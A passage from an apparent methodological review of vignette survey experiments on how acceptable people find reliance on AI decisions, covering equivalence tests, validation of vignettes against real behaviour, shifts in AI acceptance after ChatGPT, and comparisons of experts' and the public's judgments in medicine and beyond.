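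Wang and colleagues list several limits. The choices were hypothetical, participants couldn't reject both systems, and people recruited through Prolific don't represent all job seekers. All the participants judged as applicants, so the study can't compare applicants' judgments with those of onlookers. The descriptions didn't say how well an appeal or audit worked, and presented both as free of cost or delay. The experiment also doesn't show why the value of an appeal stays the same. Applicants may see an appeal as a mark of respect, but they may also doubt that appeals work in a system that makes many errors, or take an appeal as a sign that the true error rate is higher than stated.

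### A procedure for declaring agreement

Researchers can use the same kind of test to show that two groups agree. In the claims study, they would set a margin, the largest difference that counts as negligible, before seeing any data. The margin should depend on how the results will be used. If an insurer would use the same rules for checking claims whether a final refusal lowered the public's ratings by 0.3 points more or 0.3 points less than the experts', then 0.3 is a sensible margin. If researchers instead chose a margin because the sample was just large enough to meet it, passing the test would not show that the difference is negligible in practice.

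The next step is to test equivalence for each factor. The table gives some possible results for the difference between the two groups' reactions to a final refusal, assuming an equivalence margin of 0.3 points and a sample of 1,000 members of the public.

| Experts | Estimated difference | 90 per cent interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0.10 | −0.04 to 0.24 | The groups agree |
| 50 | 0.10 | −0.19 to 0.39 | Undecided |
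| 250 | 0.25 | 0.11 to 0.39 | A difference exists, but it may be negligible |
| 250 | 0.45 | 0.31 to 0.59 | The groups disagree |

Even if the groups were exactly alike, the study would show agreement at this margin only about 4 per cent of the time with 50 experts, compared with 93 per cent with 250. Stakes, confidence and domain have more than two levels, so the researcher has to test every pair of levels to keep the result from depending on the reference level. The interaction between stakes and reversibility needs its own test. It also helps to report how much each factor's effect varies between people in the same group, since groups with equal average effects can include people who respond in opposite ways.

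Groups that weigh every factor alike may still differ in leniency, so the researcher also compares their average ratings across all 72 vignettes. This comparison is less precise because each respondent's own leniency does not cancel out. With 250 experts and 1,000 members of the public, the 90 per cent interval extends about a quarter of a point either side of the estimate, so a margin of half a point is more realistic than 0.3. Average ratings are also more vulnerable to differences in who replies.

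Finally, the researcher compares how the groups rank the cases. Groups can give a factor different weight and still put the cases in the same order, as experts and the moderate public do in this invented example:

| Case | Experts | Moderate public | Strict public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small claim, correctable | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Small claim, final | 7.8 | 7 | 5.5 |
| Large claim, correctable | 6 | 6 | 6 |
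| Large claim, final | 4.8 | 4 | 2.5 |

Suppose an insurer has enough staff to check only half of its claims, and the four kinds are equally common. Both the experts and the moderate public would want it to check the large claims. The strict public would want it to check the final refusals, including the small ones, so the difference in weights changes which claims the insurer should check.

A rank correlation summarises this comparison for the 72 vignettes. It is 1 when two groups put all the cases in the same order, but noise keeps it below 1 even when the groups agree, particularly if each vignette has only five or six expert ratings. To estimate how high it would be if the groups agreed, the researcher can repeatedly draw a random sample of the public, the same size as the expert group, and correlate its ranking with that of the remaining public. If the experts' ranking matches the public's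 about as well as these samples' rankings do, there is no evidence in the data that the two groups would check different claims.

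## How well vignette answers match behaviour and last over time

An insurer could learn from the claims study which unchecked refusals people consider least acceptable, but not whether claimants would complain about those refusals or whether employees would check them. Behavioural validity is how closely the effects of factors in a vignette experiment match their effects on what people do in real situations.

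Many researchers depend on vignette answers matching behaviour. *The Past, Present and Future of Factorial Survey Experiments* (Treischl and Wolbring) reviewed 441 vignette experiments published between 1982 and 2018. *Factorial Survey Experiments to Predict Real-World Behavior* (Forster and Neugebauer, 2024) reports that 45 per cent of them were meant to approximate actual behaviour, and that this share has grown since 2010. Few studies have tested whether vignettes can do this, and the two most informative reached opposite conclusions.

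### Votes on citizenship in Switzerland

Until 2003, some Swiss municipalities held referendums on whether individual immigrants should become citizens. Voters received a leaflet briefly describing each applicant's age, sex, education, origin, language skills and integration, then accepted or rejected each applicant by secret ballot. Because researchers know what the leaflets contained, they can estimate how much each characteristic affected the vote.

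Hainmueller, Hangartner and Yamamoto (2015), in *Validating vignette and conjoint survey experiments against real-world behavior*, compared these votes with a survey they ran in 2014. They drew 1,979 citizens at random from the same municipalities and gave each ten tasks in one of five formats. The formats described invented applicants in text or in a table, singly or in pairs. Respondents accepted or rejected each applicant, except in one paired format where they had to choose between the two. The researchers later repeated the forced choice with students and staff of a university in Zurich.

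In the real votes, applicants from Turkey and the former Yugoslavia were rejected 15 to 19 percentage points more often than similar applicants from the Netherlands. No other characteristic had nearly as large an effect. The table shows how far each survey format's estimates were from the 21 effects estimated from the votes, in percentage points, and how many respondents accepted every applicant they saw.

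| Format | Average error | Largest error | Accepted everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in a table | 2 | 9 | 56% |
| Pairs as text | 3 | 15 | 63% |
| Single applicants in a table | 5 | 19 | 70% |
| Single applicants as text | 4 | 17 | 72% |
| Pairs in a table, forced choice | 4 | 21 | not possible |
| The same forced choice, university sample | 7 | 28 | not possible |

Only four of the 21 effects were large, so a survey that found no effects would have missed by only about 3 or 4 points on average. This makes the actual average error of 2 points less impressive than it sounds. The comparison of formats gives stronger evidence. Showing pairs of applicants in a table reproduced the penalty for Turkish and Yugoslav applicants almost exactly. Describing single applicants in text, the format most like the leaflets, produced no significant penalty for any origin. The university sample also showed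 no penalty for Turkish or Yugoslav applicants, but it showed a sizeable one for Germans and Austrians.

Hainmueller and colleagues think pairs work better because they make respondents pay more attention. More respondents accepted every applicant when applicants appeared singly, and such responses pull every effect towards zero. A sincere wish to accept everyone can't explain the difference, because random assignment makes people with that wish about equally common in each format. The claims study would therefore probably do better to show its eight vignettes as four pairs and collect a rating for each vignette.

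Even the best format underestimated how many of the real applicants would be rejected, implying 21 per cent when the actual figure was 37 per cent. An insurer should likewise be less confident in an estimate of the percentage of people who object to a particular refusal than in a finding that final refusals are less acceptable than correctable ones.

### Job applications in Germany

In 2022, Forster and Neugebauer sent fictitious apprenticeship applications to 3,002 German employers, one to each. They randomly varied whether the applicant had a German or Turkish name and whether they had dropped out of university. Eight weeks later, they asked the same employers to complete an online survey about very similar applicants, without revealing that the earlier application had been part of the study. The 480 employers who completed it (16 per cent) each judged eight applicants and decided which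 ones to invite.

A Turkish name lowered the chance of an invitation by 7 percentage points in the field but made a difference of 0.1 points in the survey. Having dropped out of university raised the chance by a statistically insignificant 2.8 points in the field but lowered it by 5 points in the survey. The researchers had expected the survey to match the field results better on education, since employers have no reason to hide a preference about it.

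They had also expected vignette answers to match behaviour better among people who answer honestly and carefully. But the penalty for a Turkish name didn't reappear among respondents with a low tendency to give socially desirable answers, those who took longest over each vignette, or those who valued surveys most. Restricting the field results to employers who also took the survey didn't improve the match either, but this check is weak because, with 480 applications, the margin of error for the effect of a name is about 9 points.

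The average invitation rates, by contrast, were fairly similar, at 54 per cent in the field and 59 per cent in the survey. A survey can therefore give a roughly accurate estimate of how often people do something without correctly identifying their reasons.

Pickett (2025), in *Invalidating Factorial Survey Experiments Using Invalid Comparisons Is Bad Practice*, argues that the two experiments were too different to compare. The survey used different names and photographs, and added applicants with better or worse grades and with less schooling. Only 310 of the 3,840 survey vignettes, or 8 per cent, had the same grades, social background and range of schooling as the field applications. These additions matter because the effect of one factor can depend on the levels of the others. The employers also knew that the researchers could identify them, and they had recently dealt with a fictitious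 applicant.

In their reply, *Validating Factorial Survey Experiments*, Forster and Neugebauer (2025) point out that a survey and a field experiment can never be identical, because survey respondents always know they are taking a survey. Real applicants also compete with others whom researchers can neither see nor control. When Forster and Neugebauer adjusted the survey results for the applicants' first names, the estimated effect of a Turkish name stayed at −0.1 points. The margin of error grew to about 5 points either side, which still excludes a 7-point penalty.

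Pickett's objections are good reasons to expect effects of different sizes, but they don't explain well why a penalty would disappear. The lack of anonymity is the most plausible explanation, and it affects most surveys that recruit professionals through their employers.

### Respondents, costs and the act measured

The two studies differ in at least three ways that could explain their results:

| | Switzerland | Germany |
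|---|---|---|
| Respondents | Random sample of the towns' citizens, limited to those who reported having voted on applicants | The same employers, but only the 16 per cent who replied |
| Cost of the real act | The same for a yes and a no | Staff time for each interview |
| Real act | A verdict on one applicant | A step in filling a vacancy, which depends on who else applied |

The poor results from the university sample show how much the choice of respondents can matter. In Germany, the person who answered the survey may not have been the one who handled the application, but the results were no better when the analysis was limited to people who choose apprentices on their own.

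Survey answers commit respondents to nothing, so they can differ from behaviour when acting takes effort. A Swiss voter spends no more effort on a yes than on a no, which makes the ballot much like a questionnaire. A German employer who invites a candidate has to find time for an interview, while one answering a survey can tick "invite" for all eight applicants. The wish to seem unprejudiced can't be the whole explanation, since the Swiss respondents openly penalised certain origins. However, the employers may have had more reason to seem unprejudiced, because discrimination in hiring is illegal and they were answering in their professional role.

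The two studies differed in respondents, costs and acts, so we can't tell which difference was decisive. Petzold and Wolbring (2019), in *What Can We Learn From Factorial Surveys About Human Behavior?*, kept the respondents and the act the same. They randomly divided 280 students at a German university into two groups. One group received an apparently misdirected email telling someone else that they had won a scholarship. The other group saw a picture of the email and said how likely they would be to alert the sender.

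In the survey group, 66.5 per cent said they would definitely respond, but only 37.9 per cent of the students who received the email did. The scholarship was worth either 897 or 100 euros a month. The larger sum raised the response rate in the field by 20 percentage points and the stated likelihood of responding in the survey by 0.3 points on a scale from 0 to 10. The winner's name, German or Arabic, made no significant difference in either group. The survey and field results point in the same direction, but with 140 students per group the experiment could not show whether the effects were equally large.

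Petzold and Wolbring also reviewed earlier comparisons. Vignettes matched behaviour well for choosing a home and buying a used car, but poorly for keeping lost property, hiring people with a criminal record and helping clients set up anonymous companies. For returning a lost letter or sharing a flat with someone of another ethnicity, the effects were similar but the overall rates were not. Petzold and Wolbring conclude that vignettes predict behaviour best when no strong social norm applies or the norm is easy to follow, and worst when the respectable answer is easy to give in a survey but hard to act on in life. Möller and Petzold are developing this idea further in *When Do Factorial Survey Experiments Predict Real Behavior?*, and describe the results of validation studies as highly heterogeneous.

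Evidence from rural China fits the rule. Whiting and Ma (2020), in *Validating Vignette Designs with Real-world Data*, surveyed 1,897 residents of three provinces about disputes over land rights. People who read about an invented dispute were more likely to say they would act than people with real disputes were to have acted, especially in costly ways, such as petitioning the government or going to court. Estimates of how political connections and legal knowledge affect people's willingness to act also differed significantly between the vignettes and the real disputes. The mismatch over university dropouts in Germany fits the rule less well, since there is no strong norm for how employers should treat them.

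By this rule, vignettes should be poor at predicting whether a nurse will check a triage system's advice. Professional norms favour checking, and a nurse can agree with them in a questionnaire in a second, but an actual check takes ten minutes while other callers wait. Nurses' survey answers would therefore probably overstate how often they check.

### Whether the mismatch matters for norms

One could reply that Rossi developed vignettes to measure norms, so their failure to predict conduct is not a fault. Forster and Neugebauer themselves recommend that researchers keep using vignettes to study norms, beliefs and attitudes. Suppose nurses rate the acceptability of unchecked reliance at 2 out of 10 when a life is at risk, but hospital records show that they skip the check in a third of such calls. They may skip it because they are overworked, and feel ashamed of doing so. In that case they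 would be breaking their own norm, and the survey could still have measured that norm accurately.

The German result may be similar. Employers who believe that a name should not matter can still favour German names out of habit, or because they expect customers to prefer them. If so, the survey measured the norm correctly. But the data also fit the possibility that employers hid their real standards, in which case the survey measured neither the norm nor their conduct.

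The reply works less well for Switzerland. A vote to reject an applicant is itself a judgment about who should become a citizen, and single vignettes in text form missed the main thing that influenced it. Inattention therefore seems to have distorted the measurement of a judgment, and it could do the same to ratings of acceptable reliance. (A vote is still not a pure expression of a norm, since voters may act on a dislike that they would not defend.)

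If no behaviour could ever count against a rating, researchers would have no way to discover that it measures the norm badly. They need to compare it with acts in which people judge someone's reliance on AI, rather than with acts of reliance. Several kinds of record could serve:

| Record | What it can show | What else affects it |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts of courts and disciplinary panels | Whether a professional's reliance met the required standard | The law, the harm done, and which cases settle early |
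| Votes of citizens, staff or union members | Whether a majority accepts a system or a rule for checking it | Turnout, campaigns, and other matters in the same vote |
| Complaints | Which cases people object to | Effort, and whether people know that AI was involved |
| Appeals | Which decisions people want changed | The outcome, the sum at stake and the chance of winning |
| Opt-outs | Who declines to have AI used in their own case | Defaults, delays and the quality of the alternative |

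Votes come closest to the Swiss benchmark, but few institutions hold votes on AI. Verdicts concern conduct rather than the system, so they suit the nurse's case well. Mock-juror experiments such as the one by Tobia and colleagues cannot replace real verdicts, because they are also surveys.

Complaints and appeals are common, but their numbers are hard to interpret. Suppose 40 per cent of claimants find an unchecked refusal unacceptable, whatever the sum. If 5 per cent of these people complain when they lose 100 pounds and 50 per cent when they lose 10,000, the insurer receives complaints about 2 per cent of small refusals and 20 per cent of large ones. The complaint rate rises tenfold, although nobody's standard depends on the sum. The results from rural China also suggest that silence should not be treated as acceptance, because people with real grievances often don't act on them when doing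 so is burdensome.

Letting claimants opt out before they know the outcome avoids some of these problems. An insurer could tell every customer that an AI system will assess the claim and that no employee will check a refusal unless the customer requests it, which takes one click and causes no delay. It could also tell a random half that it corrects wrong refusals and the other half that refusals are final, provided that both statements are true of their policies. The vignettes pass this test if finality affects requests as expected, even if far fewer people request a check than object in the survey.

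Researchers can also compare answers and acts person by person. *Validating a willingness to share measure of a vignette experiment* (2025) asked people in hypothetical scenarios whether they would donate their social media data, and nine months later invited the same people to join a real donation study. An insurer could survey its customers about unchecked refusals and later see which of them ask for a check. Customers would have to consent to having their answers linked to their later requests, and those who agree may be more trusting than the rest.

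### How much officials rely on algorithmic scores

It is easier to observe whether people rely on AI than whether they find that reliance acceptable. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment at a selective American university during its 2022 admissions cycle. Next to each application, admissions officers saw a score from 1 to 10 based on a model's prediction of the applicant's chance of admission. The officers used the scores to decide where to focus, and no score automatically admitted or rejected anyone.

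The researchers trained two models of similar accuracy, one on a single year of past decisions and the other on two years. For each of 19,545 applications, they randomly selected which model's score the officers saw. The models gave different scores to 14,305 applicants, with an average difference of two points. Because chance determined whether officers saw the higher or lower score for these applicants, the researchers could measure the score's influence without giving anybody a score from a model known to be worse.

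Showing the higher score raised the chance of admission by 0.42 percentage points, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.21). The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about −0.2 to 1.1 points, so the experiment rules out a large effect in absolute terms. But only about 4 per cent of these applicants got in, so an increase at the top of that range would mean about a quarter more admissions. Larger disagreements between the models didn't produce consistently larger effects.

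The experiment is good evidence that these officers did not simply follow the score. Someone who objects to using scores in admissions because they think officers just follow them would be wrong about this university, and might change their mind if they learned this. The experiment is therefore useful for identifying belief disagreement.

The experiment doesn't show how much reliance anyone considers acceptable. Officers may have ignored the score because they thought it wrong to rely on, because they found it uninformative, or because they had already made up their minds from the essays. Lee and colleagues can't tell whether officers gave the score little weight or gave it weight but disregarded small differences. Applicants might also object to a score even if it has no effect on decisions, or approve of one that has a large effect. Because a person read every application, the experiment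 didn't test reliance on a score without human review.

Other field studies that Lee and colleagues review show how much reliance depends on the setting. Judges in Virginia gave longer sentences to defendants with higher risk scores, but were lenient towards young defendants despite their high scores, and used the scores less over time. In a randomised trial, showing judges a different risk assessment for defendants awaiting trial had little overall effect on their decisions. Child welfare workers were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even if overriding it required a supervisor's approval. Judges in Kentucky more often overrode bail recommendations to impose harsher conditions on Black defendants than on comparable white ones. Respondents who read only that "a human has the final say" could imagine any of these situations.

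None of the vignette validation studies described here concerns AI. A university could give its admissions officers vignettes that vary an applicant's AI-generated score and other features of the application, then compare the score's effect on their answers with its effect on real admissions. The same officers could rate how acceptable it is to admit a borderline applicant because of the score. Some might use the score more than they consider acceptable, and others less, which a survey or a field experiment alone would not reveal.

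### Acceptance before and after ChatGPT

The results of a vignette study can go out of date even if it measured judgments accurately. In *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom*, Baumann, Urman and colleagues (2025) asked two samples of Swiss adults the same questions. They surveyed 1,514 people in January and February 2022, before OpenAI launched ChatGPT that November, and 1,488 in July and August 2023. A survey company set quotas for age, gender and language region, and weighted both samples to match the population.

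Participants judged seven decisions: identifying fake news, setting an insurance premium, granting a loan, diagnosing a patient, choosing whom to interview for a job, ending a patient's therapy and releasing a prisoner. They rated how acceptable it would be for an AI system to make each decision, and then chose how much control a human should have. The table shows the answers averaged over the seven decisions, in per cent:

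| Answer | Early 2022 | Summer 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Not acceptable at all | 23.9 | 30.1 |
| Definitely acceptable | 13.1 | 10.5 |
| Only a human should decide | 18.0 | 25.5 |
| A human should decide with advice from AI | 42.1 | 40.6 |
| AI can decide if a human always checks | 30.0 | 26.1 |
| AI can decide alone | 7.9 | 6.7 |

Acceptance fell significantly in at least four of the seven scenarios. The overall average on the five-point scale, calculated from the published percentages, fell modestly from about 2.77 to 2.60, but it did so within 18 months. Most people in both years wanted humans and AI to share the work, and the largest shift was towards leaving AI out entirely.

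The differences between scenarios were much larger than the change over time. In 2023, about 3 per cent of respondents accepted AI ending a therapy without human oversight, while around 40 per cent found it entirely acceptable for AI to identify fake news.

Baumann and colleagues also report that the gap between people with and without a university degree widened, but their regression only weakly supports this. Averaged over all scenarios, graduates were 0.04 points more accepting than people with other advanced qualifications in 2022 and 0.15 points more accepting in 2023. The increase of 0.11 has a standard error of about 0.09, so it could easily be due to chance. The gap was statistically significant in 2023 but not in 2022, which doesn't show that it grew.

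The survey can't establish that generative AI caused the drop. It had only two waves, with different people in each, and much else happened in between. News coverage of AI's mistakes may have made people expect more errors. People may also have come to understand "AI" differently, for example as a chatbot that invents facts instead of a program that calculates a premium, although both questionnaires began with the same definition. The scenarios gave no accuracy figures, so people with unchanged standards could have become less accepting because they imagined a worse system.

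### Dating and repeating a study

The Swiss citizenship survey matched votes from more than ten years earlier, probably because attitudes to immigration in those municipalities had stayed fairly stable. Researchers can't assume that attitudes to AI will be as stable, because the systems, people's experience of them and the rules for using them all change. By late 2026, even the second wave of the acceptance survey was more than three years old, so it is weak evidence of what the Swiss accept today.

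Survey dates matter particularly when researchers compare groups. On a scale from 0 to 10, the Swiss drop would be about 0.45 points. A researcher who surveyed experts in early 2022 and the public in summer 2023 could find a gap of that size even if the two groups had always agreed. Publication dates are a poor guide to survey dates, because articles can appear years later. The experiment on visas and parking permits by Horvath and colleagues came out in 2023, but its participants answered in December 2019, almost three years before ChatGPT. Researchers should report when they collected the answers and survey all groups in the same weeks.

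Repeating the claims study would show how long its results last. The second wave should use the same wording and recruitment method. With 1,000 members of the public in each wave, the comparison would almost certainly detect a change of 0.45 points in their average rating. With 250 experts in each wave, it would miss a change of the same size among experts about a third of the time, and with 50 experts it would miss it about four times in five. If it missed the change, it might seem that only the public had changed its mind. Surveying the same experts again makes the comparison more precise, but those who reply twice may differ from those who don't.

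Survey waves are easier to compare when the vignettes state how often the AI system is right, because a growing fear of errors should then affect the ratings less. The researcher can leave this figure out for a random part of each sample. If acceptance falls between waves only among people who weren't shown the figure, people have probably changed their beliefs about AI systems rather than their standard for relying on them.

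## Where experts and the public agree and differ

A fair comparison of experts and the public gives both groups the same cases at about the same time. Two medical studies come close to this: a Swedish survey about how many errors an AI system should be allowed to make, and an experiment in Germany and the United States about a physician who follows or rejects AI advice. Most other comparisons measure general attitudes to AI. They show larger gaps but reveal less about what kinds of reliance on AI people find acceptable.

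### How many emergencies an AI system may miss

In spring 2025, Arvidsson and colleagues gave Swedish physicians and members of the public the same three vignettes. These described chest pain triage, sore throat triage and the detection of heart attacks from an electrocardiogram, a recording of the heart's electrical activity. For chest pain, the table compares the nurse's performance with the errors that each group would allow an AI system:

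| | Nurse's performance | Physicians' limit for AI | Public's limit for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed, out of 100 emergencies | 16 | 5 | 0 |
| Referred unnecessarily, out of 100 other patients | 66 | 50 | 50 |

Both groups wanted AI to outperform the nurse on both counts, and their answers to the other two vignettes followed a similar pattern. The Danish radiology staff Lenskjold and colleagues polled also tolerated fewer errors from AI than from people, so medical training evidently doesn't remove this double standard.

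According to the University of Gothenburg's *AI must outperform physicians*, many members of the public wanted no missed emergencies, while physicians accepted a small margin of error. The public's limit of zero is presumably a median, since the average could be zero only if everyone had answered zero.

Baseline disagreement probably does not explain the gap, because a public that was stricter in general would also have demanded fewer unnecessary referrals. The University of Gothenburg attributes the gap to differences in how the two groups weigh missed cases against unnecessary examinations, which would make it a weighting disagreement. But different beliefs could produce the same answers. Physicians know that every test misses some cases, whereas some members of the public may think a good computer program doesn't have to miss any.

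Researchers could separate the two explanations by telling a random half of each group that no known system catches every emergency without referring nearly everyone. If the public's limit then rose to about 5, the original gap would have come from beliefs. If it stayed at zero, the public would seem to care more about missed emergencies than physicians do.

Applying the public's limit literally could leave patients worse off. Suppose a system misses 5 of every 100 emergencies and unnecessarily refers 50 of every 100 other patients. It meets the physicians' limits but not the public's. A hospital that kept the nurse instead would miss 11 more of every 100 emergencies and unnecessarily refer 16 more of every 100 other patients. People who answered "zero" may not want that. Asking them to choose between this system and the nurse would show whether they meant their limit as a condition for using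 AI or as an aspiration.

The random samples make this survey more trustworthy than most, but only about 225 physicians and 155 members of the public replied. The low response rates could explain part of the gap.

### Judging a physician who follows AI advice

Tacconelli and colleagues studied reliance in a single case, a chemotherapy vignette that Tobia and colleagues had tested on American adults in March 2020. In the vignette, a physician accepts or rejects an AI system's advice to give a standard or nonstandard dose, and the patient is harmed. The standard dose in the original experiment was 900 milligrams, and the nonstandard dose was five times that. Participants in both studies rated how reasonable the decision was from 1 to 7.

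A physician who rejects a standard recommendation gives nonstandard care, and one who rejects a nonstandard recommendation gives standard care. The design can therefore separate two possible reasons for a favourable judgment, following the AI system and giving standard care. The researchers compared four models of how people might judge the physician:

- Under the "follow AI" model, accepting the advice is more reasonable than rejecting it, whatever the dose.
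- Under the "follow standard care" model, only the dose matters.
- Under the "follow both" model, both matter. Accepting a standard recommendation gets the highest rating, rejecting one gets the lowest, and the other two decisions fall in between.
- Under the "discretionary" model, neither matters, and people consider all four decisions about equally reasonable.

The table shows the average ratings. The last three rows, calculated from those averages, show each group's overall leniency and how much each reason raised that group's ratings.

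| Recommended dose and decision | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults | German physicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, accepted | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard, rejected | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |
| Nonstandard, accepted | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Nonstandard, rejected | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Average of the four | 4.82 | 5.10 | 4.93 | 5.80 |
| Effect of following the AI | 1.22 | 0.42 | 0.19 | 0.50 |
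| Effect of giving standard care | 0.68 | 0.29 | 0.33 | 0.22 |

(The article prints the physicians' 6.07 as 60.07, which is impossible on a seven-point scale. Its confidence intervals imply 6.07.)

All four samples considered it more reasonable to accept a standard recommendation than to reject it. When the system recommended the nonstandard dose, no sample rated accepting it as significantly less reasonable than rejecting it, even though following the advice had harmed the patient. This contrasts with legal scholars' warnings that courts would punish physicians for following unusual AI advice.

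Tobia and colleagues also checked whether their averages came from two opposed camps, one that cared only about the AI's advice and one that cared only about standard care, and found no sign of them. Ratings of each vignette clustered around a single peak, and 77 per cent of participants rated the importance of both reasons at or above the midpoint of the scale.

### Leniency and weight in the malpractice experiment

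The clearest difference between experts and the public is that experts are more lenient. The 248 German physicians gave higher average ratings than the 1,358 German adults for every vignette, by 0.6 to 1.3 points, which looks like baseline disagreement. In the researchers' own analysis, the physicians were 0.67 points more lenient than the 1,202 American adults, while German adults were 0.19 points stricter than the Americans. Nationality therefore can't explain the physicians' leniency.

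Careless answers can't plausibly explain the difference either. Random ratings average 4 on this scale, so if German laypeople shared the physicians' views, nearly half of them would have to have answered at random to lower their average from 5.80 to 4.93. The researchers had also already excluded people who failed attention checks.

Physicians and laypeople may also have differed for other reasons. Physicians may judge a colleague leniently, or they may know from experience that careful doctors often disagree about treatment. In the second case, the difference would come from a belief about how doctors practice, because the question asks what other reasonably careful practitioners could have done. The instructions also differed, with laypeople imagining themselves as jurors and physicians as medical experts advising on the case. The physicians all came from four academic hospitals and took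 part without pay, so they may have been unusually interested in AI.

A follow-up could ask physicians to judge a lawyer who relied on AI, and lawyers to judge the physician. If each profession were lenient only towards its own members, solidarity would explain the leniency better than expertise would.

There is less evidence on whether the groups weigh the two reasons differently. Tacconelli and colleagues conclude that the "follow both" model fits all the groups best, but also that the physicians gave AI advice somewhat more weight. Following the AI raised the physicians' ratings 0.31 points more than it raised German laypeople's. Calculated from the published standard deviations, the 95 per cent confidence interval for this difference runs from about −0.1 to 0.7, which is compatible with both equal weights and a sizeable difference.

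The "follow AI" model fits the physicians' answers about as well. They rated accepting the nonstandard dose as highly as accepting the standard one, and the effect of standard care on their ratings was not statistically significant (p = 0.23). The experiment had only about 62 physicians per vignette, too few to determine which model describes them.

The equivalence tests are also inconclusive. The researchers counted physicians' ratings for accepting and rejecting nonstandard advice as equivalent, but their margin was half a standard deviation, about 0.7 points. That is about as large as the 0.72-point difference between accepting and rejecting standard advice, which they treated as meaningful.

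The American results also changed between 2020 and 2023. The four vignettes ranked in the same order, which the researchers take as a successful replication. But the effect of following the AI fell by about two-thirds, from 1.22 points to 0.42, a drop far too large to be due to chance. Americans may have become more tolerant of physicians who overrule AI, since the rating for rejecting standard advice rose most, from 3.87 to 4.74. However, the two studies recruited through different survey companies, so the samples may not be fully comparable.

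### What clinicians and patients worry about

An older Japanese survey found small gaps between doctors and the public on most questions. *Acceptance of the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Medicine* (Tamori, Yamashina and colleagues, 2022) reports a November 2018 survey of 399 doctors and 600 members of the public about AI that diagnoses and treats patients without a doctor. On a scale from 1 to 5, doctors were slightly more willing to use it (3.43 against 3.23). The two groups gave nearly the same answers on concern about who would be accountable for an accident (3.91 and 3.93), whether AI would diagnose accurately (3.11 and 3.06) and whether the law should regulate it (4.01 and 3.99). The largest gap was in how much they said they knew about medical AI (2.66 for doctors and 2.12 for the public).

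Men made up 87 per cent of the doctors and half of the public respondents. Gender alone could explain the gap in willingness only if men were about half a point more willing than women in both groups. But the doctors were also older, and the survey didn't adjust for age or gender. The survey is now most useful as a historical record, because participants answered four years before ChatGPT was released and had no specific system in mind.

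Groups with similar overall attitudes may still have different reasons for them. In *Patients’ and Physicians’ Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis*, physicians, unlike patients, mainly expressed doubts about reliability. They wanted to know a system's error rates, how many false alarms it raised and what data its developers had trained it on. They also worried that "the software will never say that it doesn't know," as one radiologist put it, and will give an answer even where a physician would remain uncertain.

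Kuo, Freethy and colleagues (2024), in *Stakeholder perspectives towards diagnostic artificial intelligence*, reviewed 44 studies based mostly on interviews and focus groups, and likewise found that patients, clinicians, researchers and healthcare leaders have different priorities. In one study, Canadian patients talked about fear of the unknown, trust and human connection. In another, Swedish professionals tied trust to reliability, transparency and quality checks. Australian women in a third study broadly accepted AI in breast screening, as long as humans stayed involved and the system performed well. Interviews and focus groups can't show how common a view is, and Kuo and colleagues found that most of the studies had interviewed clinicians and that patients were underrepresented.

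When a vignette gives a model's confidence as "95 per cent probability", a physician may wonder who tested the system and on which patients, while a patient may wonder whether a doctor will still come to the bedside. The vignette should answer both questions.

Experts and the public may also disagree about who is responsible for a mistake. According to *From Assistance to Autonomy*, the protocol for a vignette experiment in Romania, surveys show that the public mostly holds physicians responsible when AI-assisted care causes harm, whereas physicians more often blame developers and institutions. Physicians have an obvious interest in that answer. Researchers who ask whether the nurse in a vignette acted acceptably should therefore ask separately who is liable, so that respondents don't use one rating to answer both questions.

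Expertise doesn't necessarily make people better at catching an AI system's errors. In two experiments reported in *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (2026), an AI system told physicians that some patients were especially sensitive to a treatment. In fact, the treatment worked equally well for everyone in the first experiment and for nobody in the second. Despite seeing the results, most physicians gave the treatment more often to the patients the AI had classified as sensitive and judged it more effective for them. An earlier study found the same error in the general population. These findings weaken the argument that experts should set the standard because they will notice when the system is wrong. They don't show what physicians consider acceptable, since the experiments measured skill in using AI advice.

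### AI experts are more optimistic but want control too

Three recent studies compare AI experts with the public, but they measure attitudes to AI more than views on acceptable reliance. None measures whether participants think a person was right to act on a system's output without checking it. Someone who expects AI to improve medicine may still object to the nurse's conduct, and someone pessimistic about AI may accept it if the worst outcome is a week of itching. The studies are still useful because they show what each group is likely to assume when reading a vignette.

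The largest is a survey for the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. McClain, Kennedy and colleagues (2025), in *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, compared 5,410 American adults with 1,013 authors and presenters from 21 AI conferences. Both groups answered between August and October 2024. Some of the results, in per cent, were:

| Answer | AI experts | Public |
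|---|---|---|
| AI will have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years | 56 | 17 |
| More excited than concerned about AI in daily life | 47 | 11 |
| AI will benefit them personally | 76 | 24 |
| Highly concerned about job losses | 25 | 56 |
| Highly concerned about inaccurate information from AI | 70 | 66 |
| Highly concerned about biased decisions by AI | 55 | 55 |
| Want more control over how AI is used in their lives | 57 | 55 |
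| Little or no confidence in companies to use AI responsibly | 55 | 59 |

Experts and the public differ most about the effects they expect AI to have and hardly at all about errors, bias and control. Majorities of both also worry more that the government will regulate AI too little than that it will go too far. So the experts are optimistic about AI but don't want it left unsupervised. These findings are only loosely relevant to acceptable reliance, because "control over how AI is used" could mean anything from privacy settings to a right to have a human decide.

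Much of the gap between experts and the public concerns predictions, so it looks like belief disagreement. The experts' predictions are not always more optimistic than the public's. Sixty-two per cent of experts expected AI to reduce the number of jobs for truck drivers, compared with 33 per cent of the public. However, a person's general liking for AI may also influence their predictions, and the survey can't separate that influence from differences in belief.

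The gender of the respondents explains part of the gap. Among the experts, 63 per cent of men but only 36 per cent of women expected AI to have a positive effect on the country. Overall, 56 per cent of experts did, which implies that about three-quarters of the experts who answered were men. With equal numbers of men and women, the expert figure would have been about 50 per cent, and the gap between experts and the public would have been 33 percentage points instead of 39. Female experts were still more positive than men in the general public, of whom 22 per cent expected a positive effect.

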